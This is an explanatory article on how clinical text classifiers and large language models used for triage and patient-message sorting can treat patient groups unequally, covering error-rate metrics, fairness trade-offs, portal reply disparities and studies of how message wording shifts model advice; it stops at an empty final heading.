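# How text classifiers in clinical triage and diagnosis can treat patient groups unequally

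## Text classifiers in clinical care and the errors they make

A text classifier is software that reads text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, or a score that is later converted into a label. In clinical care, the label might be "urgent", "refill request", "likely opioid misuse" or a number on an emergency triage scale. Hospitals and clinics run classifiers on the notes clinicians write in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file a hospital keeps on each patient, and on the messages patients send their care team through a patient portal, a secure website or app. By 2017, more than 95% of US hospitals had an EHR and more than 80% collected clinical notes electronically, according to *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a screening tool for opioid misuse.

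These tools make mistakes, as nurses and doctors do. The mistakes raise a question of fairness when they affect some groups, such as women, Black patients or older people, more than others. A single accuracy figure will not show this difference. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a method for auditing clinical risk models, warn that a model can perform strongly overall while its rate of missed cases differs sharply between groups.

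### From text to action

Suppose a patient writes through the portal that she needs more of her blood pressure tablets, and adds in the last line that her chest has felt tight since Sunday. The software converts her words into numbers, which the classifier uses to compute a score for each label, say 0.85 for "medication request" and 0.35 for "urgent". The classifier flags a message as urgent if its "urgent" score is above a threshold that someone has already chosen. If that threshold is 0.30, a nurse sees the message at once, but if it is 0.40, the message goes in with the refill requests and may wait until the next day.

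The program at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, follows this general pattern. It labels messages by topic, such as medication requests or respiratory symptoms, and forwards them to a regional team of medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists and doctors. Other labels mark the more urgent messages. Kaiser's Southern California medical group began using its own sorting tool in March 2023. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reported that the group's researchers wanted to know whether software could sort messages more reliably than the patients who send them.

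*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* describes a screener for opioid misuse at UW Hospital in Wisconsin. Software copies patients' notes out of the EHR, and a language-processing engine extracts the key features as coded medical concepts, so two phrases for the same drug can get the same code. A model then estimates the risk of opioid misuse from the codes. When it flags a patient, the clinician sees an alert in the record. The alert can lead to a consultation with the addiction team, which can start medication, offer counselling or refer the patient to treatment outside the hospital. Before the hospital installed the screener, a patient got that consultation only if the treating clinician thought to order it.

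Lowering a model's threshold catches more true cases but interrupts staff with more false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) gives figures for a tool that uses notes and measurements to predict which intensive-care patients will get worse within 24 hours. Such deterioration is rare, occurring in 2.8% of cases. At a threshold of 0.47, the tool catches 26.6% of the true events and produces about three false alerts for every correct one.

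Developers build classifiers in two main ways, and bias can come from a different place in each. One way is to train a model on labelled text. Kaiser Permanente used about 20,000 messages that triage nurses and physicians helped to label. Training adjusts the model to match the labels, so it learns the labellers' habits. The other way is to ask a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text, to choose from a list of labels in its instructions. DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University, built a system of this type for an endocrinology clinic. Staff can redefine the categories as their work changes, and nurses see the predicted category before they open a message. An LLM that works from instructions alone has not learned the habits of local labellers, but it brings associations from its original training text. It also often returns only a label, so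 the clinic has no numerical threshold to inspect or change. Developers can combine the two approaches by training an LLM further on local labels. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* (Shifa, Ali and Foulger, 2025) compared models with this extra training to models given only a few examples.

### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should give it. In 94% of US emergency departments, the nurse at the entrance triages patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that two emergency physicians devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) defines the scale's five levels.

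| ESI level | Who belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1 | A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as one who has stopped breathing |
| 2 | A patient at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | A stable patient who will probably need two or more kinds of resources |
| 4 | A stable patient who will probably need one kind of resource |
| 5 | A stable patient who will probably need none |

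The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, then whether the patient is at high risk. She counts resources only if both answers are no. She counts by kind, so three different blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets and prescription refills don't count. Finally, she looks at the vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make her consider whether the patient needs a more urgent level.

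Levels 3 to 5 are therefore partly a forecast of what the staff will do. If doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients than for another with the same complaint, even a perfectly accurate forecast will give the first group less urgent levels.

Nurses often assign the wrong triage level. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which they chose the correct level 59% of the time, and a finding that they were about 43% accurate in judging whether a patient was high risk. It also cites evidence that the errors differ by patient group. Black patients in the Veterans Administration system received less urgent scores than white patients, and several studies found under-triage of older people. A hospital that wants to train or test a classifier will naturally use its own past triage levels, which will include errors like these.

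One alternative is to rank messages by urgency instead of assigning each one a level. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) train LLMs to choose the more urgent of two portal messages, and rank the messages through a tournament of such comparisons. Someone still has to judge which of two messages is more urgent.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, and over-triage means rating the patient as more urgent. Under-triage harms the patient herself, and the harm can be permanent. For septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, Roy and colleagues cite a mean fall in survival of roughly 7.6% for each additional hour before effective antimicrobial treatment. Over-triage mostly harms other people. It gives a bed and a nurse's attention to someone who could have waited, and in a full department a sicker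 patient may wait instead. Staff also learn to ignore true alarms after repeated false ones. Sometimes over-triage harms the over-triaged patient too, through unneeded antibiotics or, where a tool predicts death in hospital, a premature conversation about the goals of treatment.

Over-triage is also a fairness problem. If a classifier overestimates how urgent one group's cases are, other patients move down the queue, even when it labels them correctly.

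### Measuring the errors

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier fails to flag. Clinicians more often quote its complement, sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80% means a false negative rate of 20%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier flags, and its complement is specificity. An error-rate gap is the difference in either rate between two groups of patients. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

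In a hypothetical example, a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 patients to detect a condition that affects 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B. The tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| With the condition, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| With the condition, missed | 40 | 20 |
| Without the condition, flagged | 80 | 90 |
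| Without the condition, not flagged | 720 | 810 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240 = 66.7% | 80 of 170 = 47.1% |

The tool has the same error rates in both groups, missing one in five ill patients in each. But a nurse who follows up the flags will find that two in three are correct in Group A and fewer than half in Group B. She might reasonably start to take Group B's flags less seriously, even though 80 of the flagged patients in that group have the condition.

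The effect grows as the condition gets rarer. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* reports that manual screening identified opioid misuse in 1.1% of 56,227 hospitalizations. At that prevalence, a tool with the sensitivity and specificity in the table would be correct in about 8% of the cases it flagged.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks, before anyone applies a threshold, match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a score of 30%, for example, about 30 in 100 should have the condition. As a fairness criterion, calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Scores can lose calibration when a classifier is used in a new place. The opioid researchers had to adjust theirs because misuse was less common at the second hospital than where they had developed the classifier.

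Calibrated scores can still produce a different PPV in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that this happens when the groups' scores are distributed differently. If one group's flagged patients cluster just above the threshold and another's sit far above it, a flag indicates a lower average risk in the first group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova wrote about criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants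 and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With rates that far apart, a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to illness just as well. Let p be the prevalence of a condition in a group of N patients. The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Divide the incorrect flags by the N × (1 − p) patients without the condition, and the result is the false positive rate, FPR:

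FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Group A, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, the 10% in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no mistakes.

Suppose a hospital requires two-thirds of flags to be correct in both groups. It can keep the false negative rate at 20% in each, but Group B's false positive rate must then fall to 4.4%, with 40 false flags instead of 90. A stricter threshold would also miss more ill patients, so the tool would have to become better at telling ill from well in Group B than it is in Group A. Alternatively, the hospital can hold both groups to the 4.4% rate, but the tool then misses 129 of Group A's 200 ill patients. When Chouldechova did the same exercise with the COMPAS data, matching the false positive rates while keeping the rating equally reliable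 raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. Chouldechova thought that letting PPV differ might be better, at least in some cases, and noted that using separate thresholds for each group is one way to do it.

Separate thresholds can equalize false positive rates between groups, but patients with the same estimated risk can then get different treatment because of the group they belong to. In a simulation with prevalences of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a calibrated score and finds that the higher-prevalence group has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared threshold. Lowering the threshold for the lower-prevalence group to 0.30 equalizes the false positive rates at 26.9%. Some people will find the resulting difference in treatment harder to defend than the original difference in false positive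 rates.

No formula can determine which of these to accept. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of LLMs that assign ESI levels, likewise conclude that choosing a criterion in medicine is a value judgement. How the tool is used can guide that choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, while a physician who reads a score against one threshold needs calibration above all. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues would compare the rate of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, but they leave the final choice to the hospital.

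Some critics think error rates are the wrong thing to equalise. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that a higher false positive rate in one group does not show that any member ran an unfair risk of error, since differences in prevalence alone can cause the gap. On its account, poor calibration, or a threshold that differs between groups without good reason, would be real evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a false positive rate depends on who is in the group. If Group A in the table gained 800 healthy people who write only about refills and whom the tool never flags, its false positive rate would halve to 5%, but the same 80 people would still be falsely flagged.

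The same objection applies to false negative rates, because even a well-calibrated score will miss more cases in a group where many are borderline. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not by itself prove unfair treatment. The gaps are still worth examining because a missed patient goes without care whatever the explanation, and in triage that seems reason enough to check the false negative rate first.

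All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Chouldechova warned that they may not be, because many offenders are never caught. Similarly, some patients' illnesses are never diagnosed. Suppose Group B's true prevalence is also 20%, but doctors have recorded only half the cases. The tool works as it does in Group A and flags 240 people, 160 of them correctly. Against the records, only 80 flags appear correct and 160 appear false, giving a PPV of 33% and a false positive rate of 17.8%. Someone who trusted those records might raise the threshold for Group B, and the tool would then miss more of the patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose.

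### Where inequality enters, and how auditors look for it

Developers train and test classifiers against reference labels, which they treat as the correct answers, but these labels are wrong when an illness has gone undiagnosed. Roy and colleagues point to a widely used US algorithm that measured health need by health costs and so gave Black patients lower scores than comparably ill white patients. Clinical text can also differ between groups before any software processes it. Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* that people differ in when they seek care and physicians differ in the words they use for them. A model can then pick up a proxy, a detail such as a medication name that carries information about group membership without stating it. A single threshold for everyone will miss more patients in a group whose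 illness tends to produce lower scores. Staff may also dismiss a correct flag, or show automation bias by following a wrong one despite other evidence.

Researchers check for these errors in two main ways. In a counterfactual test, they change one detail of a text, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the classifier's output changes. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which it does. In an outcome-based test, they compare the classifier's outputs with what later happened to real patients. Neither test is widely used on clinical text. When Anadria and colleagues searched the literature in October 2023, they found 24 applied studies that assessed fairness, most of them concerned with gender, race or ethnicity, and every hospital in them was in the United States. The two tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Young and Matthews found a model whose calibration was nearly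 equal for men and women, but which still changed its triage level for some patients when only the name and gender changed.

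## Patient portal messages and the staff decisions that classifiers learn from

In most practices, a message that a patient sends to her doctor through a portal goes first to a pool, an inbox shared by several staff members. A nurse or medical assistant reads it and either answers it or forwards it to the doctor. A hospital could train a classifier on the records of these decisions. If staff forward some groups' messages less often, the classifier may learn to do the same.

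### The shared pool

*Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes how portal messages are handled at Mass General Brigham, a health system in eastern Massachusetts with two large teaching hospitals. Patients address each message to one person, usually their primary care doctor, but nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff screen it first, answering what they can and forwarding the rest. Many health systems expect a reply to go out within three business days.

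The pool protects doctors' time, which is under growing pressure. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). They rarely state outright how serious the problem is. The person sorting the messages has to judge urgency and complexity quickly, often from a few lines of text, so the way a patient writes can easily influence the judgement.

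### Who hears back from the doctor

Mitchell Tang, a health policy researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues tested this idea in *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style* (JAMA Network Open, August 2026). They analysed 3,619,390 message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham from 2021 to 2023, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026). Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of the threads, but the clinician the patient had addressed replied to only 32.0%.

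According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), the researchers then compared patient groups, holding constant the patient's other illnesses and earlier use of care, the time of sending, and the clinician and practice that received the message. Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than white patients to get any reply, a relative difference of 1.4%. The gap was larger for replies from the clinician they had written to, at 3.7 points, a relative difference of 11.6%. Hispanic patients, patients who preferred a language other than English, and patients whose education ended with high school also fared worse. So did patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, including those who also had Medicare.

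White patients sent 83.0% of the threads and Black patients sent 3.7%, according to HealthDay's *Factors identified in disparities of response to patient messages* (2026). Black patients still sent about 134,000 threads, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

To look for the cause, the researchers took a random subsample of about 990,000 English-language threads and described each by its content and style. A text classifier sorted the threads into 20 topics without training on labelled examples. The style measures were word count, reading level, sentiment, expressive punctuation, polite language and the opening of the message. The researchers used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of each gap was associated with content and how much with style.

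A decomposition usually multiplies each feature's effect on replies by the difference in how often the feature appears in two groups' messages. Suppose that, other things being equal, leaving out a greeting lowers the chance of a doctor's reply by 10 percentage points, and that 40% of one group's messages lack a greeting, against 30% of the other's. The difference in greetings then accounts for 10% of 10 points, or 1 point, of the gap in reply rates. Adding up these amounts for every style feature gives the part of the gap that style explains, and the same sum for topics gives the part that content explains.

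| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Explained by style | Explained by content | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients | 48.0% | 5.7% | 46.3% |
| Hispanic and white patients | 34.9% | Less than zero | More than 65% |
| High school education and college degree | 60.5% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% | 47.1% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. Content has a negative share for Hispanic patients because the gap would have been wider if they had written about the same topics as white patients.

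If the gap between Black and white patients was about as large in the subsample as in the full data, style accounts for roughly 1.8 of the 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 replies from the intended clinician per 1,000 threads. The remaining 1.9 points or so are unexplained. They could come from staff reacting to a patient's name or record, or from unmeasured features of the messages.

The greeting mattered most. Clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name (about 35% of all messages) and to 25.7% of messages with no greeting (29%). In Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*, Tang said that "beginning a message with 'Dear Dr. Tang'" seemed to make Tang much more likely to reply.

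The intended clinician also answered longer threads more often, replying to 49.7% of those with 200 or more words but only 21.0% of those with 25 or fewer. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or positive sentiment got more replies. Patients from the disadvantaged groups more often sent short messages with neither mark, which contributed to each of the gaps.

Clinicians answered 26.8% of messages containing "please" and 33.8% of those without it. These are raw rates, and the kind of request that people begin with "please" most likely explains the difference. Clinicians personally answered 19.6% of refill requests and 50.2% of questions about blood pressure, which is how triage should work.

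The same caution applies to the other style features. A 200-word message about blood pressure probably contains more medical facts than a 20-word one, yet both would get the same topic label. Some of what the study counts as style may therefore be clinical content that 20 topics are too coarse to capture. This explanation fits the greeting less well, because using a doctor's surname doesn't indicate how ill a patient is, although people who use it may know their doctor better or ask for different things. The study cannot prove that style caused the difference, but it argues that a hidden cause is less likely because the pattern held across topics and patient groups.

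The researchers also excluded messages written in languages other than English, about 1% of the total. That figure understates how many patients are left out, because many who would write in another language never send a message. In Rotenstein and colleagues' 2021 data from the same health system, 44.4% of patients who preferred English and had a primary care visit that year also sent a message, compared with 17.1% of those who preferred Spanish. Spanish speakers who wrote got a reply within one business day 58.0% of the time, compared with 68.4% for English speakers, and a gap of 4.1 percentage points remained after adjustment. A classifier trained on the researchers' messages would have little Spanish to learn from, and the decomposition does not measure how staff treat messages in Spanish.

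### When a nurse's reply is the right one

In *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*, Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024) raise an objection to their own findings, which is that a lower rate of replies from doctors does not necessarily mean worse care. They studied Boston Medical Center, where half the patients have incomes at or below the federal poverty level, partly because race is less correlated with income and education there than in most places.

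They examined 57,704 threads that patients sent between January and November 2021. After adjustment, Black patients were 3.95 percentage points less likely than white patients to hear from an attending physician, a senior doctor with full responsibility for patients, and 3.01 points more likely to hear from a registered nurse. Overall reply rates were similar. Before adjustment, 66.3% of Black patients' threads received a reply, compared with 64.2% of white patients' threads.

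Tang and colleagues noted that a nurse is the right person to reply to many requests, and that they knew of no research comparing the benefits of a doctor's reply with those of a nurse's. They also had no access to the text of the messages, so they could not rule out that the groups were asking for different things. The 2026 study weakens that explanation, because topics accounted for so little of the gap between Black and white patients, but it doesn't rule it out, because messages on the same topic can differ in urgency. "Blood pressure" covers both a patient who wants to know which arm to measure and a patient whose last reading was alarming, and a nurse would rightly treat them differently.

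Response rates also can't show whether staff under-triaged patients' messages. Measuring that requires a judgement of what each case warranted, which neither of Tang's studies has. White patients' messages could instead be over-triaged, if staff send doctors long, courteous messages that a nurse could have handled. Others waiting for the doctor would then wait longer. Either error could produce the same gap in replies, but the two would need different remedies.

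The studies also do not establish that anyone was harmed. A message might appear unanswered because the clinic phoned the patient instead. Rotenstein and colleagues checked for this by counting phone calls and visits to the same clinic within one or three business days, and the differences between groups remained. But they acknowledge that no one has clearly linked reply rates or reply times to patients' health. The data do not show how often a message about chest pain sits in a pool, or which patients this happens to, though it is a reasonable concern.

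### Message classifiers in use

*Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaiser Permanente's message classifier in Northern California. The classifier was trained on about 20,000 messages labelled by triage nurses and physicians. It went live in the health record in May 2022, and its developers update it every two months.

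Between April and August 2023, the software processed 4,709,261 messages and gave at least one label to 77.6% of them. The most common label was "medications", at 32.8%. The software marked 359,144 messages, or 7.6%, as "emergent", meaning that someone should review them quickly. A message can have several labels, and 148,357 were labeled both "emergent" and "medications". A system that allowed only one label might have labeled some of those "medications" and not marked them for quick review.

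The labels determine who sees a message first. Of the messages they evaluated, regional staff resolved 31.9% before they reached a doctor's own inbox. Medical assistants and telephone staff resolved 21.4% of all evaluated messages, doctors on the regional team 7.2% and pharmacists 3.3%, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*.

Liu and colleagues report how often the software applied each label, but not how often it was right, either overall or for any patient group. More than a million messages got no label. If short messages are harder to classify, the groups who tend to write them would be over-represented among these, but the published counts do not show whether this happened. The software labelled 29,120 messages as having non-English content. The label at least makes these messages visible to staff, but it does not show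 whether the software recognises an emergency described in Spanish.

Kaiser's Southern California group evaluated its own tool in 2026 on more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. TechTarget reports that the tool categorized messages correctly 81% of the time, compared with 44% for the older system, in which patients sorted their own messages. The developers accepted more false alarms for serious symptoms because they considered a missed emergency worse. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* reports that the time clinicians took to receive and read the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

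These large gains may have helped disadvantaged patients most. The Federation's article gives the example of someone who writes that they feel weak and can't move an arm, without knowing that a stroke must be treated quickly. Under the old system, that patient had to recognise the urgency themselves. A tool that detects it should help people with the least medical knowledge most.

Neither account of the evaluation reports accuracy by patient group, so the overall figure of 81% doesn't show whether the tool worked equally well for all of them. If a group sent 4% of the messages and the tool categorized only 60% of those correctly, 81.9% accuracy for everyone else would produce the same total. The accounts also don't identify who decided the correct category for each message.

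Some hospitals have used a general-purpose LLM instead of a classifier trained on local labels. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a pilot at Stanford in which GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted messages into four categories so that a second model could draft a suitable reply. The pilot excluded messages not in English and messages sent on a patient's behalf, so it could not have revealed problems with either.

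PMR-Bench, a benchmark for comparing models, contains the pairs of messages that Gatto and colleagues used to train and test LLMs on ranking by urgency. Its 1,569 messages come from three sources, and their reference labels were produced in two ways. For 1,121 posts from a medical forum on Reddit and 388 real portal messages from a US hospital, an LLM read the clinician's reply and inferred how urgent the problem was. If the clinician told the patient to go to the emergency department, the message was placed at level 1 of six, and if the clinician advised self-care, it was placed at level 5. Members of the research team wrote the other 60 messages, and triage nurses and physicians compared those in pairs, choosing which patient should come first.

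Two of the clinicians judged the same 20 pairs and disagreed on three. For the real and Reddit messages, the researchers kept a test pair only if an LLM, checking the replies twice with different prompts, found the answer clear both times. The test therefore omits many of the borderline cases in which a nurse's impression of the writer might change the decision. Even so, the best model ranked only 77% of the pairs of real messages correctly.

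Gatto and colleagues give some results by patient group, which the published accounts of the Kaiser tools do not, but only for sex and age and only for messages their team wrote. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly put the less urgent patient first in 46 of 68 pairs (67.6%) when that patient was a man, and in 133 of 367 pairs (36.2%) when that patient was a woman. A model with extra training on the task had a smaller gap, with error rates of 39.7% for men and 25.1% for women. Neither model's errors were significantly associated with which patient was older.

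The result for men rests on only five patients. The test inbox held 30 messages, so each one appears in 29 pairs, and men appear 145 times in the results. One or two men whose messages sounded worse than their condition was could have produced most of the gap. Gatto and colleagues regard a thorough study of bias as a separate task and recommend one before anyone uses such a model. They report no results by race, language or insurance, the characteristics for which the message studies found gaps.

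### Do classifiers inherit staff habits?

Both of Tang's studies warn that AI trained on such data could perpetuate existing inequalities. The likelihood depends on what the classifier learns from.

Unequal treatment would be hard to avoid if a hospital used its own past responses as labels. In Mass General Brigham's records, doctors were more likely to reply to messages that were long or included a greeting. A classifier trained there to predict whether the doctor will reply would use both features, whether or not they had anything to do with illness. Withholding the patient's race would not prevent unequal treatment, because writing style would act as a proxy for race.

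The classifier could also make the staff's pattern more extreme. Suppose it used only the greeting and forwarded any message with at least a one-in-three chance of a doctor's reply. It would forward every message that opened with the doctor's name, because 38.7% of those got a doctor's reply, and no message without a greeting, because only 25.7% of those did.

Past responses depend on the clinic as well as the message. In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, Hispanic patients' threads were 4.6 percentage points less likely than white patients' to get a reply within one business day. Adjusting for patient characteristics, postcode and time of sending reduced the gap to 2.4 points, and comparing patients within the same clinic reduced it to 1.1. The authors suspect that some clinics had fewer staff or slower procedures. A classifier trained on the whole system's records could treat slow replies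 from a short-staffed clinic as a sign that its patients' problems were less urgent.

Of the tools described here, the models trained on PMR-Bench's real messages come closest to this case, since their labels derive from past replies. Those labels depend mainly on what the clinician advised, and less on who replied or how soon. If clinicians offer one patient an appointment and tell another with the same symptoms to rest at home, the labels will preserve the difference. Messages that nobody answered get no label, so the model never learns from them. The models are instructed to judge urgency by medical content and not by tone. Experiments that rewrite the same message in different styles could test whether they follow this instruction.

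The argument is weaker for Kaiser's Northern California tool. A nurse labelling messages for training has a narrower task than one clearing a pool. She has to decide whether a message concerns a rash or a refill, and a missing greeting should hardly affect that. She also has no reason to keep messages out of a doctor's inbox. The "emergent" label leaves more room for judgement, and the same nurse may take a terse message less seriously in both settings. The label counts don't show whether this happened. The tool could also fail terse writers because their messages contain too little information, regardless of staff habits.

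A classifier might even narrow the gap. Tang and his co-authors suggest that AI could summarise the essential medical content of a message and remove its style before anyone sorts it. A summary that kept the symptoms and dropped the greeting would give the nurse one less irrelevant cue, but it would create a new error if it also dropped a symptom that the patient had mentioned only in passing.

Only measurement can show which of these has happened. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tests clinical decision support and language models on messages from Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, who visit emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally. Testing a tool on the patients it will serve is clearly better than relying on a single figure for everyone. But a hospital also needs results for other patients on the same task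 to find a gap between groups.

Clinicians could relabel a random sample of messages without seeing the patient's name or the software's answer, and the hospital could then compare false negative rates for the urgent label across groups. Kaiser could also look at patients who needed emergency care within two days of writing about the same problem, and count how many of their messages the software had failed to mark as emergent. That count would leave out patients who stayed at home despite a serious illness, so it would work best alongside the relabelled sample.

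## How the wording of a patient's message changes a model's advice

At Mass General Brigham, doctors answered some styles of message more often than others, but the researchers could not rule out that patients who wrote differently also had different medical needs. The effect of wording is easier to test with an LLM, because researchers can reword a message without changing the medical facts and see whether the advice changes. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has done this in three studies, and the advice often changed. In the first study, rewording led to some patients missing care they needed, while in the latest it led to more unnecessary care.

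### Nine rewrites of the same message

For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used two sets of health questions: 61 messages from invented cancer patients, each with a short medical record, and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. They had excluded cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, such as prostate cancer. They made nine altered copies of each message to imitate the writing of patients they considered vulnerable.

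One message comes from a 51-year-old woman who started new drugs for melanoma a month ago. She has had a rash for a few days and wants to know whether her treatment caused it.

| Rewrite | Patients it stands for | What happens to the rash message |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs … Is this a side effect …?" |
| Sex swapped | Women | The record now describes a man |
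| Sex removed | Non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns | The record now describes an "individual" |
| Uncertain tone | Patients with health anxiety | "I think I've developed a rash … Is this perhaps a side effect …?" |
| Colourful tone | Patients with a dramatic manner | "Oh god, I've developed a rash … Is this really a side effect …?" |
| Typos | Patients with limited English or little experience of technology | "… over the pastV feWw days" |
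| Extra spaces | The same groups | Random gaps appear within and between words |
| Exclamation marks, all capitals, all lower case (three rewrites) | Mainly the same groups | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH …" |

An LLM, Llama-3-8B, made the changes to sex and tone. A simple program made the other five, for example by inserting or replacing a letter at 3% of positions.

Four models then answered every version: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medical use. Each wrote a full reply, and Llama-3-8B extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in to see a clinician, and whether they need a test, a referral or some other medical resource.

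LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions would change even without a rewrite. The researchers measured how often this happened by sending the original message again, then subtracted that rate from their results. A result of 7 points means that rewriting the message changed 7 more decisions per 100 than resending the original did.

### Less care after rewriting

All nine rewrites changed the advice about managing at home. The reported average increase is about 7 to 9%, but individual figures range from 5.4 points for capitals to 12.9 for colourful language. Decisions about visits and tests mostly changed by less than 3 points. Colourful language again had the largest effect, at 5.4 points for visits and 6.9 for tests.

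These figures count changes in both directions. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the 7 to 9% as a rise in advice to stay at home, which overstates the rise. The researchers counted reductions in care separately and found that rewriting raised the share of patients newly told to manage at home by 4.6 points on average. They also checked the advice against clinicians' replies, which they had for 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts. Wrong advice to manage at home rose by 4.1 points on average, and by 5.9 points after colourful rewriting.

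Overall accuracy did not change, so a hospital that looked only at that figure would have missed the extra patients wrongly kept at home.

Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Across most of the rewrites, the models were also more likely to drop advice to see a clinician for women than for men, including for women who needed the visit. The result for extra spaces needs some caution because, in the paper's printed example, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of a woman's message about her rash. This may be a typesetting fault, but if the models received the same text, the result partly measures their response to a contradictory sex marker.

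Removing the sex markers did not remove the differences in advice. The researchers asked each model to guess the patient's sex from the neutral text. No model was right more than 60% of the time, but the advice still differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Among the cancer patients, GPT-4 gave no urgent advice to anyone it guessed was a woman. It is unclear whether GPT-4 treats a case as less urgent when it presumes the patient is a woman, or guesses "male" when a case sounds urgent.

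In a separate test, the researchers had AI agents turn 1,333 cases written in the style of medical exams into conversations between a doctor and a patient. They left out the two changes of tone because clinicians had written the original cases. The other seven rewrites lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether the models received the case as a vignette, a conversation or a summary.

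The researchers also repeated the main experiment with the models' randomness turned off. They report that 24% of decisions changed on average, but their table lists the same figure for unaltered messages, so this check does not show how large the effect was.

### Adding human readers

People might also have changed their advice when the wording changed. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students the same three questions. The dataset contains 800 texts, which are versions of 200 cases. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

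The students recommended managing at home more often than the four models did, with an average difference of about 37%. The students' decisions on the original texts also predicted their decisions on the reworded ones better than the models' original decisions predicted theirs. The researchers concluded that sex and style affected the models more than they affected the students.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks because the researchers used mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. A model that answers "no" to every case is perfectly consistent, but the mutual information between its answers is zero because they never vary. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so they would have scored low on those two questions however consistent they were.

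When the students read AI-written summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer resources, but the models' overall recommendations changed little. A hospital that summarises portal messages to remove their style could therefore also change its nurses' decisions.

### The physician benchmark

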